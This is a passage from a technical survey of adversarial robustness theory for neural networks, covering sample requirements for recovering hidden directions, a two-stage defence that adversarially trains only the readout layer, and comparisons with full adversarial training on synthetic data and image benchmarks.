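The d² sample requirement comes from taking a single step from a random start. With n samples, the noise in the gradient is about √(d/n) relative to the length of w, while the signal is about 1/√d, so the signal exceeds the noise only if n is well above d². Far fewer samples contain enough information to find the hidden directions. Bruna and Hsu describe a 1992 estimator that averages y·(xxᵀ − I) over the data and takes the leading eigenvectors, which needs only about d samples for a single direction. They also describe a 2020 algorithm by Chen and Meka that recovers the hidden subspace of any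 noise-free multi-index polynomial from a number of samples linear in d, up to logarithmic factors.

### Has the gap between d and d² closed?

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues left open whether several directions could be recovered as efficiently as one. Specialised algorithms already came close, so the remaining question was whether neural networks trained by gradient descent could do the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) largely settle this question for ordinary prediction in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, first posted in November 2025.

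Taking several gradient steps on the same dataset, instead of one, reduces the number of samples needed. While the weights and the network's output are small, each step multiplies every neuron's weights by the same noisy matrix. After t steps the noise has shrunk to about (d/n)^(t/2), while the weakest signal is still about κ^(−t)/√d. The signal exceeds the noise once the number of samples n is more than roughly d^(1+1/t)·κ². At d = 10,000, ignoring κ and constants, this requires 10⁸ samples for one step, 10⁶ for two and 10⁵ for four.

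Each step also amplifies the strongest hidden direction relative to the weakest by a factor of κ, so if training continues for too long, all the neurons collapse onto the strongest. The best compromise is about √(log d / log κ) steps. The number of samples is then d^(1+2√(log κ / log d)), times logarithmic factors and constants. The exponent tends slowly to 1 as d grows. With κ = 2, it is still about 1.55 at d = 10,000.

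Zhang and colleagues say their theorem covers every target that the one-step procedure can learn. It also covers others, because the choice of loss function acts as a label transformation. With a Huber loss, which grows more slowly than squared error for large errors, a network can learn sums of He₄ terms, whose average Hessian is zero.

The theorem excludes staircases, in which the network can learn some directions only after it has learned others. *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the generative exponent to such cases by splitting the hidden subspace into stages, and the hardest stage determines how many samples are needed. For polynomials the exponent is at most 2, so specialised algorithms need only about d samples, but nobody has shown the same for neural networks learning staircases.

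Zhang and colleagues bound only the ordinary test error, and do not show that their first layer is a DFL or an SFL. If that layer were used in the two-stage defence, a rough calculation suggests that the amount of data the readout needs would no longer be strictly independent of d. The readout needs more data when β is small, and after t steps with k = 2, β is about κ^(−t). This is 1/16 for κ = 2 and the four steps that suit d = 10,000. The right number of steps grows with d, so β shrinks, though more slowly than any power of d.

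Both of these results train one layer at a time. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that start from weights of ordinary size and train all layers together. The labels are sums of one even function applied to each hidden direction. The network first fits the mean of the label, then shifts its weight into the hidden subspace, then concentrates it on neurons along the individual directions. The proof uses slightly more than d³ samples, which isn't meant to be the smallest possible number. The last phase suits these labels but leaves little weight on neurons between the individual directions, and a robust readout may need those neurons.

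### What happens if the first layer stays random?

Training can also leave the random first-layer weights fixed and fit only the readout, without recovering the features. In ordinary learning, this requires many samples. Lee and colleagues note that methods with fixed, rotationally symmetric features need about d^q samples to learn a polynomial of degree q, even if it depends on a single direction.

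Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, derived an exact formula for the adversarial risk of a network with a random first layer. The layer consists of N random unit vectors, and the readout is trained adversarially against ℓ2 attacks. The inputs are Gaussian and the label is linear, y = u·x plus noise, with u of length 1. The formula holds as N, the input dimension d and the number of samples n grow in proportion, and simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 matched it closely.

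With three samples per dimension and ε ≥ 1, the trained network did worse than one that always outputs zero, at every width and noise level plotted. At ε = 1 without noise, a linear predictor given u still does slightly better than the zero output. Training could have produced the zero output by setting every readout weight to zero, so the readout must have overfitted, becoming robust on the training examples but not on new ones. Adding neurons often increased the adversarial risk. The risk rose steadily with width even at ε = 0.1, with noiseless labels and at least 100 samples per dimension.

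These results don't isolate the effect of the features, because the readout had no regularization and little data in the worst cases. But they show that adversarially training the readout is not enough to make up for a first layer that has learned nothing.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The guarantees for both recovery procedures assume Gaussian inputs with independent coordinates of equal variance. The sample requirements in the table and the theorems of Zhang and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Hassani and Javanmard rely on the same assumption.

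Part of the argument holds without Gaussian inputs. If the inputs have mean zero and the independence assumption holds, then E[y·x⊥] = E[y]·E[x⊥] = 0, where x⊥ contains the coordinates outside the hidden subspace. The average of y·x therefore lies in the hidden subspace, and this remains true if the label is transformed. Gaussian inputs give the nonlinear gradients their simple form and make it possible to count the samples required.

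Even the simple average of y·x can point away from the hidden direction u if u·x is not independent of the coordinate at right angles to u. This can happen even when the original coordinates of x are independent of each other. Suppose x has two independent coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, u = (0.8, 0.6) and y = (u·x)³. The average of y·x is then (1.376, 1.368), which is 8 degrees away from u, and more data doesn't correct the error. With standard Gaussian inputs, the average would be exactly 3u.

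Bruna and Hsu report that for single-index models the theory of the information exponent carries over to any distribution that looks the same in every direction. It also carries over to distributions close enough to Gaussian if the exponent is at most 2. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues point out that Gaussian inputs with unequal variances can make recovery easier, and that their robustness guarantee extends to these cases.

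Another approach, which drops the Gaussian assumption, is to estimate the gradient of the expected label at many inputs and find the subspace that these estimates span. The expected label changes only along the hidden directions, so its gradient always lies in the hidden subspace. Bruna and Hsu note that this method recovers every hidden direction under weak conditions, but simple versions may need a number of samples exponential in d. A refinement from 2001 first makes a rough estimate of the subspace, then averages more heavily across the directions that seem irrelevant. Its rate of convergence depends exponentially on k instead of d.

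## How is the readout made robust, and how much extra data does it need?

Feature recovery gives a first layer whose neurons point along the hidden directions. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues then train the readout against attacks, using n further examples that played no part in the recovery. This second stage of their algorithm keeps W fixed, draws the neurons' biases b at random between −r_b and r_b, and chooses the readout weights a that minimize the average worst-case error on the n examples:

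(1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of (aᵀσ(W(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b) − yᵢ)², subject to ‖a‖ ≤ r_a/√N.

The biases let the readout build curved functions. With one hidden direction u, a ReLU neuron σ(u·x + b) outputs zero until u·x reaches −b, where it has a kink, and then rises in a straight line. If every bias were zero, every kink would be at zero, and the network could only produce two straight lines meeting there. Random biases spread the kinks out, and the readout weights set how much the slope changes at each one. The kinks have to cover all the values that u·x can take after an attack, so r_b grows with ε.

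The limit on a restricts the network and also bounds the effect of an attack. It implies that the absolute values of the N readout weights add up to at most r_a. Each row of W has length 1 and the ReLU's slope never exceeds 1, so an attack of length ε can move the output by at most r_a·ε. The adversarially trained readout that Hassani and Javanmard studied had no such limit, and it overfitted.

### Finding the worst attack

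For any fixed attack, the prediction is linear in a, so the squared error is convex in a. Taking the maximum over attacks and averaging over examples preserves convexity. Training the readout therefore has no local minima that aren't global, whereas training all the layers together can have many.

The attacker's problem is harder because a gradient search can miss the worst attack. For example, suppose a network with one hidden coordinate z computes max(z, 0) + 4·max(−z − 0.5, 0), with z = 0.1, y = 0 and ε = 1. The slope at 0.1 is positive, so a gradient search moves right and stops at z = 1.1, where the squared error is 1.21. The worst attack moves left to z = −0.9, where the squared error is 2.56. If the search misses such attacks during training, the readout minimizes an underestimate of the empirical adversarial risk. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove their guarantees for the exact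 minimizer and leave how to compute it to future work.

No efficient method can find the worst attack on every network, unless P = NP. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that checking whether a network's output stays within given limits is coNP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. This holds for any set of allowed inputs that contains an open set, as an attack ball does. These are worst-case results about arbitrary weights, so trained networks may be easier to check.

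One exact way to find the worst attack is to check each of the network's linear pieces. Each ReLU neuron divides the input space in two at the boundary where it switches on. Within each resulting piece, the network is linear, so the worst attack is easy to find. With N neurons and d input dimensions, there can be roughly N^d pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can do much better in general, under a standard assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A hundred neurons can divide a 100-dimensional space into 2¹⁰⁰ pieces, or about 10³⁰, but a plane into at most 5,051.

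Reducing the search from d dimensions to k therefore helps. If every row of W lies in the hidden subspace, then w_j·x = (Uw_j)·(Ux), and the network depends on the input only through the k coordinates of Ux. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues suggest estimating the subspace from the rows themselves, for example by principal component analysis, and projecting the inputs onto it. The projection should stay in the network after training, so that changes outside the estimated subspace don't affect the output and searching k dimensions is enough to find the worst attack. For a fixed k, searching all the pieces takes time polynomial in N, and the worst attacks found this way also give the gradients for the convex problem in a. The projection thus makes exact training of a ReLU readout feasible in principle when k is small.

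The shortcut requires all the first-layer weights to lie close to the hidden subspace, whereas the definitions of a DFL and an SFL allow some neurons to point elsewhere. Projecting the inputs would change what those neurons compute. Only the March 2025 version of the paper states this condition; the conference version omits it. The one-step procedure for several hidden directions meets the condition because its guarantee covers every neuron, but the guarantee for the single-direction procedure covers only a share α of them. Deleting the neurons that point elsewhere would be a natural remedy if the subspace can still be estimated, since the proof already gives them a readout weight of zero.

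### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems say how many examples and neurons, and how small a direction error ζ, are enough to ensure

AR(trained network) ≤ AR\* + η

with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. They rely on the independence assumption. The inputs must also have mean zero and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and the labels may grow at most polynomially, but neither has to be Gaussian.

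AR\* depends on the class of predictors the network is compared with. Theorems 4 and 5 use a broad class, the pseudo-Lipschitz predictors, whose slope along the hidden directions grows at most polynomially with distance from the origin. Theorems 6 and 7 use polynomials of a fixed degree p. The polynomial guarantees need much less extra data, but the best polynomial may be less robust than the best predictor in the broad class.

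Theorems 4 and 6 assume that the first layer comes from an α-DFL. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their requirements are:

| | Pseudo-Lipschitz predictors | Polynomials |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for the readout, at least | ε₁⁴/(α⁴η²) · (ε₁²/η̃)^(2k+4+4/k) | ε₁^(4(q+1))/(α⁴η²) |
| Neurons, at least | (ε₁/√η̃)^(k+3+2/k) / (αζ^((k−1)/2)) | ε₁^(q+1) / (αζ^((k−1)/2)√η̃) |
| Direction error ζ, at most | (η̃/ε₁²)^(k+2+1/k) | η̃/ε₁^(2(q+1)) |

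Here ε₁ is the larger of ε and 1, so the bounds do not improve for attack budgets below 1. If the activation function is a polynomial, q is its degree. For ReLU networks, q is the larger of p − 1 and 1. The adjusted tolerance η̃ is the smaller of η and η²/AR\*.

None of the entries contains d, but the exponents of the pseudo-Lipschitz bound contain k, the number of hidden directions. When η is small and AR\* is fixed, halving η multiplies the number of readout examples in that bound by about 4 million for k = 1 or 2, and by about 3 billion for k = 5. In the polynomial bound, halving η multiplies the number by 4 for every k, although the omitted constants still depend on k.

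Theorems 5 and 7 instead assume an (α, β)-SFL, whose neurons are random draws within the hidden subspace. The number of neurons then no longer depends on ζ. With α = β = ε = 1, η̃ = 0.01 and k = 5, the polynomial bound falls from about 100,000 neurons to about 100. With k = 1, it rises from about 10 to 100. An uneven spread of directions requires more examples, because their number grows as 1/β⁴. For β = 1/16, the value estimated earlier for four gradient steps with κ = 2 and k = 2, the number is 65,536 times larger than for β = 1.

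### Why the tolerance has to be adjusted

Suppose the best predictor misses the label by r and the trained network differs from the best predictor by e. The squared error is then (r + e)² = r² + 2re + e². Without an attack, if the best predictor is the expected label, r averages to zero at every input, and so does 2re. Under attack, r includes the shift that the attacker causes, and the attacker can give this shift the same sign as e. Then 2re can be much larger than e², and to keep it below η the proof requires e² to be about η²/AR\*.

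The earlier example with stray weights shows that this can happen. With ε = 1 and no noise, stray weights of 0.01 on 99 irrelevant coordinates raised the standard risk by 0.01 and the adversarial risk by 0.18. Reducing the stray weights to 0.001 cuts the increase in standard risk a hundredfold, to 0.0001, but cuts the increase in adversarial risk only elevenfold, to 0.016. With label noise of variance 1, the same reduction cuts the increase in adversarial risk a hundredfold too, from 0.036 to 0.00036. The adjustment is therefore needed in some problems but too pessimistic in others.

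### Where the bounds come from

The proof divides the excess risk into a generalization error and an approximation error. The generalization error arises because the readout minimizes an average over n examples instead of the true adversarial risk. The approximation error arises because even the best readout on the given neurons may have an adversarial risk above AR\*.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues bound the generalization error by showing that the average adversarial loss over the examples is close to the true risk for every allowed readout at once. They use a cover, a finite list of readouts such that every allowed readout has nearly the same adversarial loss as one on the list. The length of the shortest such list is called the covering number, and its logarithm determines how many examples are enough.

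An attack complicates this step, because different readouts have different worst attacks. But if the losses of two readouts differ by at most t under every possible attack, their worst-case losses also differ by at most t:

|max F − max G| ≤ max |F − G|.

*Bridging the Gap* (Xiao and Sun, 2024) also uses covers to study deep networks under attack. Because a single entry in the cover has to match a readout under all attacks, the paper introduces a "uniform covering number". Its upper bounds for adversarial training match the best known bounds for standard training, so robustness need not make this kind of bound worse.

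The list stays short because a few neurons can approximate the full readout. The average of m neurons, drawn at random with probabilities proportional to their absolute readout weights and given the right signs and scale, has an error of order 1/√m. The error also depends on r_a and on the size of the neurons' inputs. An attacked neuron receives w·x + w·δ + b. Since w has length 1, the typical size of w·x doesn't grow with d, and w·δ is at most ε. The number of examples needed therefore doesn't depend on the dimension, and it depends only logarithmically on the number of neurons. For ReLU networks, the number of examples is about r_a⁴(ε₁⁴ + r_b⁴)/η².

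The approximation error depends on how large the readout weights have to be. The target is h, the function of the hidden coordinates from Theorem 1. With one hidden direction, any smooth h is a straight line plus a weighted sum of ReLUs, and the weight of each ReLU is the curvature of h at its kink. With several directions, the proof combines functions that each depend on one direction, much as z₁z₂ can be built from (z₁ + z₂)² and (z₁ − z₂)².

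For polynomials of a fixed degree, moderate weights are enough. Theorem 6 lists r_a as constant up to logarithms, but r_a grows with ε in the proof, and part of the exponent 4(q+1) comes from this growth. A general function of k variables can vary sharply in many directions, so the proof sets r_a to about (ε₁/√η̃)^(k+1+1/k)/α. Most of the large exponent in the pseudo-Lipschitz bound comes from the fourth power of r_a.

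Having finitely many neurons adds to the approximation error, because each neuron must represent all the nearby directions and biases. Any slight tilt of the neurons out of the hidden subspace adds to it too. If w·u = 1 − ζ, the part of w perpendicular to u can have length about √(2ζ), or 0.14 when ζ = 0.01, so an attack outside the subspace can still shift that neuron's input by up to about 0.14ε. The theorems limit ζ to keep the combined effect of these shifts small.

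### The total number of samples

For single-index polynomials with Gaussian inputs, the recovery procedure from the previous section needs about d/ζ² samples. With a constant attack budget, the polynomial guarantee allows ζ to be about η̃, so the total is about

d/η̃²

samples, again without constants and logarithms. For several hidden directions, the one-step procedure brings the total to about

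d² + d/η̃².

The readout adds a negligible number of samples to either total. Suppose d = 10,000, η = 0.1, AR\* = 0.5 and ε = 1, and set all the omitted constants to 1. Then η̃ = 0.02. To recover several directions, the d² term requires 100 million samples and the other term requires 25 million, while the readout requires 100.

When the comparison is with the broader pseudo-Lipschitz class, the single-index total becomes about d/η̃⁸ plus a term that doesn't depend on d. With k directions, the second recovery term becomes d/η̃^(2k+4+2/k), so k affects how much data recovery needs as well as how much the readout needs.

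Larger attacks raise the bounds steeply. The polynomial bound on the readout's examples grows as ε^(4(q+1)) once ε exceeds 1. At q = 2, doubling ε from 1 to 2 multiplies it by 2¹², or 4,096, so the readout in the example would need about 410,000 examples. The permitted direction error ζ also shrinks by a factor of 64. Even if AR\* stays the same, this multiplies the d/ζ² term in the number of examples needed for recovery by 4,096, from 25 million to about 100 billion, and the term then exceeds the d² term.

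These are upper bounds on the number of samples needed, and nobody has shown that robust learning needs that many. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues say that a more careful analysis could probably improve the dependence on the tolerance. The growth with ε also cannot match the number of samples actually needed in every problem when attacks are very large. In the noiseless example y = u·x, the best linear predictor stops changing once ε exceeds about 1.25, but the bound keeps rising.

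### Is robust learning "just as easy as standard learning"?

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues conclude that robust learning is "just as easy as standard learning". Their theorems support this with respect to how the number of samples grows with d. For a constant attack budget and tolerance, the total number of samples needed for robust learning contains the same powers of d as the number needed to recover the features. By contrast, Schmidt and colleagues found a √d gap for ℓ∞ attacks.

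The paper also says that the number of additional samples does not depend on the dimension. This is true of the readout's examples, but the bounds do not establish it for the whole procedure, because robustness can require more accurate directions. In the example with d = 10,000, ordinary prediction allows a direction error of about η = 0.1, which requires 1 million samples in the d/ζ² term. The robust guarantee uses η̃ = 0.02, which requires 25 million, and the difference is proportional to d. Some of this difference may come from the proof, since its adjustment to the tolerance is stricter than necessary in the noisy linear example.

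The claim also omits constants, which may be large, and the computation needed to find the worst attack, which ordinary training doesn't require. It doesn't guarantee accuracy under attack either, because AR\* itself can be high, as in the earlier noiseless examples. A network can then come within η of AR\* from a modest number of samples and still be nearly useless against an attacker.

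## Is the two-stage defence better than adversarially training every layer?

The guarantees for the two-stage defence show that, under certain assumptions, a robust readout on features from standard training is enough. They don't show that this beats the usual defence, which is to train every layer adversarially. Training every layer adversarially could produce the same first layer and readout, so the lowest risk it could reach is no higher than that of the two-stage defence. Any advantage of the two-stage defence must therefore come from what gradient descent finds in practice. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues compared the two approaches on synthetic data and handwritten digits.

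### The synthetic experiments

The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors with d = 100, and the label depends on one hidden direction u through a ReLU, tanh or He₂. The network has 100 ReLU neurons, and the attack budget is 1. Each adversarial training step draws 300 new examples (500 for He₂ when u is unknown), attacks them and updates the weights. The error under attack is measured on 10,000 separate test examples and averaged over three runs.

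The baseline trains all layers adversarially from random weights. Two variants start with every neuron pointing along u, and two start with first-layer weights from standard training. In each pair, one variant freezes the first layer and the other trains it adversarially.

Starting from u lowered the adversarial test error considerably compared with the baseline, and so did starting from the learned directions, although standard training recovered u only approximately. Overfitting can't explain the baseline's higher error, because every batch was new. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues suggest that adversarial training of the first layer may be suboptimal here even with unlimited data, and they leave open what features it learns.

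A single neuron shows how attacks can get in the way of feature learning. Suppose that y = u·x without noise, and that the predictor is t·(v·x), where v has length 1 and t is a small positive readout weight. To first order in t, the adversarial risk is

AR ≈ 1 − 2t(v·u) + 2·0.80·ε·t.

Using the neuron lowers the adversarial risk only if its overlap with u, v·u, is above 0.80ε. A random neuron in 100 dimensions typically has an overlap of about 0.1, so at ε = 1 adversarial training pushes its readout weight to zero. The neuron then receives no gradient that would turn it towards u. Under standard training, any positive overlap is enough for the neuron to lower the risk. Once standard training has raised the overlap above 0.80, using the neuron also lowers the adversarial risk at ε = 1. A hundred neurons can partly avoid this problem, since a combination of them can point along u even if none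 of them does. But even when a predictor already points along u, increasing its readout weight from zero initially lowers the risk only a fifth as fast at ε = 1 as it does without attacks.

Two details limit what we can conclude from the experiments. The plots count only adversarial training steps, so they leave out the additional examples that the two-stage defence used for standard training. The attack may also be weaker than its budget allows. Each step moves every coordinate by 0.1 in the direction of the gradient's sign. With 100 coordinates, one step has Euclidean length 1, and further steps with the same signs add nothing after the projection. If the entries of u are random and the neurons point along u, this attack moves u·x by only about 0.80 instead of 1. All the methods faced the same kind of attack, so their ranking is more trustworthy than the error values.

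### Handwritten digits and larger image networks

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues ran their test on real images with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They trained one version adversarially for 11 epochs (passes through the training images). The other had 10 epochs of standard training and then 10 of adversarial training. The two schedules take roughly the same computation. The table gives the accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, with the standard deviation over three runs.

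| Attack size ε (ℓ∞) | Adversarial training only | Standard, then adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91 ± 1% | 93.8 ± 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 82 ± 2% | 87.2 ± 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 69 ± 2% | 75.3 ± 0.6% |

Standard pretraining reduced errors by about 30% at the two smaller attack sizes and 20% at the largest. However, the experiment did not test the two-stage defence, because the second phase retrained all the layers. In a network with several layers, no single layer contains the whole low-dimensional projection, so it is unclear what to freeze. The attacks were also ℓ∞, for which the theorem about hidden directions fails. Training was short too, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 89% accuracy at ε = 0.3, better than either version here. Part of pretraining's advantage may therefore be a faster start that longer training would erase.

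Larger experiments also favour starting without attacks. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned every layer of six image networks with standard pretraining on five new tasks, such as telling aircraft models apart. Adversarial training at full strength from the first epoch delayed learning. At an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, validation accuracy began to rise only around epoch 10 for a set of varied objects, epoch 25 for cars and after epoch 30 for aircraft, whereas it rose from the first epoch without attacks.

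Their remedy is to train on unperturbed images of the new task first and then raise ε gradually to its target. At ε = 4/255, this schedule improved ordinary accuracy in all 30 combinations of network and task. Accuracy under attack rose in 21 of them, in one case from 4.8% to 32.0%, and fell in the other nine by up to about 5 percentage points. So the order of training matters for large networks too, but these results again involve ℓ∞ attacks and training every layer.

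### When standard training learns the fragile features

All of this assumes that standard training finds features worth keeping. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2025) describes data for which it does not. The inputs are images divided into patches, and each class has two feature vectors, a robust one r and a non-robust one v. All these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each patch contains either α·r or β·v for the correct class, plus noise.

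Robust features, such as a cat's ears, are strong but rare, while non-robust features, such as the texture of its fur, are weak but common. In the simplest case, this means that the robust feature's strength α is much larger than the non-robust feature's strength β, but the sum of α³ over the robust patches is much smaller than the sum of β³ over the others. The attacker can change every coordinate by an ε about as large as β, which is enough to replace the non-robust feature v in a patch with that of another class, but not enough to erase the robust feature r.

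Li and Li train a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every patch. They prove two results for large patch dimension:

- After standard training, the network classifies almost all new images correctly. But an attack that swaps the non-robust features fools it on almost every image, and the attacker doesn't need to know the network's weights.
- After adversarial training, the network classifies almost all new images correctly under every attack within the limit.

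Their simulation shows why. It has two classes and images of 16 patches. One patch contains a robust feature of strength 2, and the other 15 contain non-robust features of strength 1. Let A and B be a filter's weights on the robust feature r and the non-robust feature v. The activation function behaves like z³ for small inputs, so early in training A grows at a rate proportional to 2³·A² = 8A², and B at a rate proportional to 15·1³·B² = 15B². If both start from the same small value, B grows without limit under this approximation by the time A has roughly doubled. In the real network, B stops growing once the network classifies the training images correctly, and by then the gradient is too small for A to catch up.

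In the simulation, ε is 1.2. The attacks that Li and Li use in training take one gradient step, so they are weak while the weights are small, and adversarial training begins much like standard training. Once B is large, the attack erases v from every patch and B stops growing. The robust feature keeps a strength of at least 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 under attack, so A continues to grow. Before this switch, which came after about 150 epochs, the network had perfect ordinary accuracy but zero accuracy under attack. Afterwards, its accuracy under attack began to rise.

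The result depends on the balance between strength and frequency. If the robust feature had strength 3, its growth factor would be 27 instead of 8, and by the same calculation even standard training would favour the robust feature.

The answer also depends on which norm bounds the attack. Li and Li prove their theorems for ℓ∞ attacks and say that they extend easily to others, including Euclidean ones. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all the patches at full strength at once. With a single Euclidean budget for the whole image, erasing v from 15 patches takes a change of length √15 ≈ 3.9, while erasing r from its one patch takes a change of length 2, so r, the supposedly robust feature, is easier to erase. Their assumptions always lead to this reversal, because if the non-robust features have the larger sum of cubes and each is weaker than any robust one, they also have the larger sum of squares.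 The extension to Euclidean attacks therefore seems to need a separate budget for each patch.

Li and Li also tested their account on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They used a method from a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, whose main findings *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduced on CIFAR-10. For each image, they searched for another that produces nearly the same features in a trained network. They used a standardly trained network to make a non-robust version of each dataset and an adversarially trained one to make a robust version. They then trained networks on the original images, with either standard or adversarial training, and tracked their accuracy on both versions. On all three datasets, networks with standard training were more accurate on the non-robust version, while adversarial training narrowed that gap and improved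 accuracy on the robust version. This result is partly built into the method, which defines non-robust features as those that a standardly trained network uses. The attacks were again ℓ∞, with limits of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the others.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's earlier theory of feature purification explains the benefit of adversarial training without assuming a separate set of non-robust features. It assumes that each input combines a few patterns from a large collection. Standard training then produces neurons that mostly respond to the right pattern but also contain a small mixture of many others, which attackers can exploit. Adversarial training removes these mixtures. The stray weights of 0.01 in the earlier linear example are a simple case of this mixture.

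The two-stage defence keeps whatever mixtures standard training leaves in the first layer, but the readout can average some of them away. If each of 100 neurons has a stray part of length 0.14 and these parts point in unrelated directions, the average of the neurons has a stray part of length only about 0.014. Averaging doesn't help if all the neurons share the same mixture.

### Why the two theories are compatible

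The two theories disagree about standard training because they describe different data. In a multi-index model, an accurate prediction requires all the hidden directions, so missing one leaves an error that further training can reduce. In Li and Li's data, either feature is enough to identify the class. Standard training learns the one that grows faster, and learning the other would then reduce the error very little.

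Li and Li's data don't contradict the theorem about hidden directions. Both r and v carry information about the label, so the independence assumption can hold only if the hidden directions include both. Recovering the features then requires learning both, which standard training fails to do.

A robust readout depends on the first layer having learned robust features. In the earlier example with the label 0.1a + 10b, learning both features lowers the standard training loss, and the readout can then drop the fragile b. In the 16-patch simulation, however, a first layer from standard training responds almost entirely to non-robust features. If we freeze it, an ℓ∞ attacker can replace nearly all of the readout's input, and even the best readout can do little better than chance. Adversarially training every layer succeeds on the same data.

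Standard training followed by adversarial training of all layers could avoid both problems. The network learns useful directions in the first phase, before attacks weaken the training signal for them, and the second phase can still add robust features that the first missed. In Li and Li's analysis, adversarial training from scratch also learns non-robust features first, so a standard first phase would probably do little harm. Both the MNIST experiment and Ngnawé and colleagues' schedule use this order.

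### Tests with frozen features

The closest test of the two-stage defence on large image networks is discouraging. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) adapted pretrained networks to new tasks by training only a small share of the weights. After standard pretraining, the adapted networks either failed to become robust or remained much less robust, even with adversarial training on the new task. Ngnawé and colleagues report that in these experiments, adversarially training only a linear readout on non-robust features "fails dramatically".

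Unlike the networks in the theory, these networks take their features from a different task, so the features may lack directions that the new task needs. The features are also the output of many layers. In the two-layer theory, an attack of length ε changes the input to each neuron by at most ε. A deep network has no such limit unless its training imposes one, so a small change to the image can greatly alter its final features. No choice of readout weights can undo that if all the useful features move together.

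Other kinds of training without attacks may give better features. A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing noise from them. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) put ordinary readouts on the frozen features of such a model. Without any adversarial training, one linear readout had 72% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49% under a 20-step gradient attack. But extracting the features involves random noise, which can mislead an attacker's gradient search without making the network robust. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) tested such readouts with an attack that averages over the noise, and their accuracy under attack fell substantially. With the noise held fixed, the features were still more robust to small attacks than those of a standard classifier, but they needed robust training to be competitive.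 These readouts were ordinary, so the results don't show how much an adversarially trained readout could add.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) is a theoretical study of simplified transformers that adapt to a new classification task from unperturbed examples in their input, without changing their weights. Adversarial pretraining makes them optimally robust, but standard pretraining doesn't, even with unlimited data. Unlike the two-stage defence, this setting has no later stage in which a readout could learn to withstand attacks, so models with standard pretraining get no adversarial training at all.

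### The leading ℓ2 defence on CIFAR-10

The best-performing defence against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 adversarially trains the whole network. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks defences by their accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the attacker can change it by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, or about 0.009 per number if the change is spread evenly.

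| Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| Adversarially trained network from 2019 | 90.83% | 69.24% |
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.00% |

Wang and colleagues' recipe adds images from a diffusion model to the training data. Huang and colleagues, who call it the state of the art in adversarial training, use sets of 1, 20 and 50 million such images, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images. The best result so far comes from adversarial training with a lot of extra data, not from freezing standard features. But the networks in the ranking differ in size and training data, so their scores don't isolate the benefit of training every layer adversarially.

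Huang and colleagues also examined what the networks learn, using ℓ∞ attacks. Training on the generated images led networks to low-rank representations, which vary along relatively few directions. Training a network's features to resemble those of a diffusion model improved robustness further, but did so by using more of the available dimensions. So low-dimensional features may help with robustness on images, but they are not the only way to get it.

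## Can robustness be put in the features instead of the readout?

The two-stage defence takes its features from standard training and makes the readout robust. One can instead learn features that barely change under attack, then train an ordinary readout on unperturbed inputs. This would be useful when many tasks share the same features, because only the features would need robust training and each new task would need just a new readout.

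### Why stable features can be enough

A feature map φ turns an input x into a list of features φ(x). It has Lipschitz constant L if

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

for every input and every change. A linear readout v predicts v·φ(x), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality an attack of length ε moves this prediction by at most L‖v‖ε. Under squared error, the worst loss is therefore at most

(|v·φ(x) − y| + L‖v‖ε)².

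This is the formula for a linear predictor with L‖v‖ in place of ‖w‖, except that it is an upper bound. It also applies to the two-layer networks of the two-stage defence, where L is at most √N for N neurons and the limit on the readout weights again gives a bound of r_a·ε.

A small L alone does not make the network robust. Multiplying every feature by 0.01 makes L a hundred times smaller, but the readout then needs weights a hundred times larger to make the same predictions, so L‖v‖ stays the same. The features have to differ a lot between inputs with different labels and very little between an input and its attacked copies. Ordinary training does nothing to keep ‖v‖ small unless it penalizes large weights.

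### Linear projections

The simplest feature map is a projection φ(x) = Wx, where W has r rows and r is smaller than d. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the classifier predicts the sign of v·Wx + b. The margin m = y(v·Wx + b) is positive when the prediction is correct. An attack changes v·Wx by (Wᵀv)·δ, which is at most ε‖Wᵀv‖ in size. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as the attack is shorter than

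radius = m / ‖Wᵀv‖.

An attack slightly longer than this radius, along Wᵀv with the right sign, changes the prediction, so the radius is exact. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) derives this certificate and its ℓ∞ counterpart, which divides the margin by the ℓ1 norm of Wᵀv.

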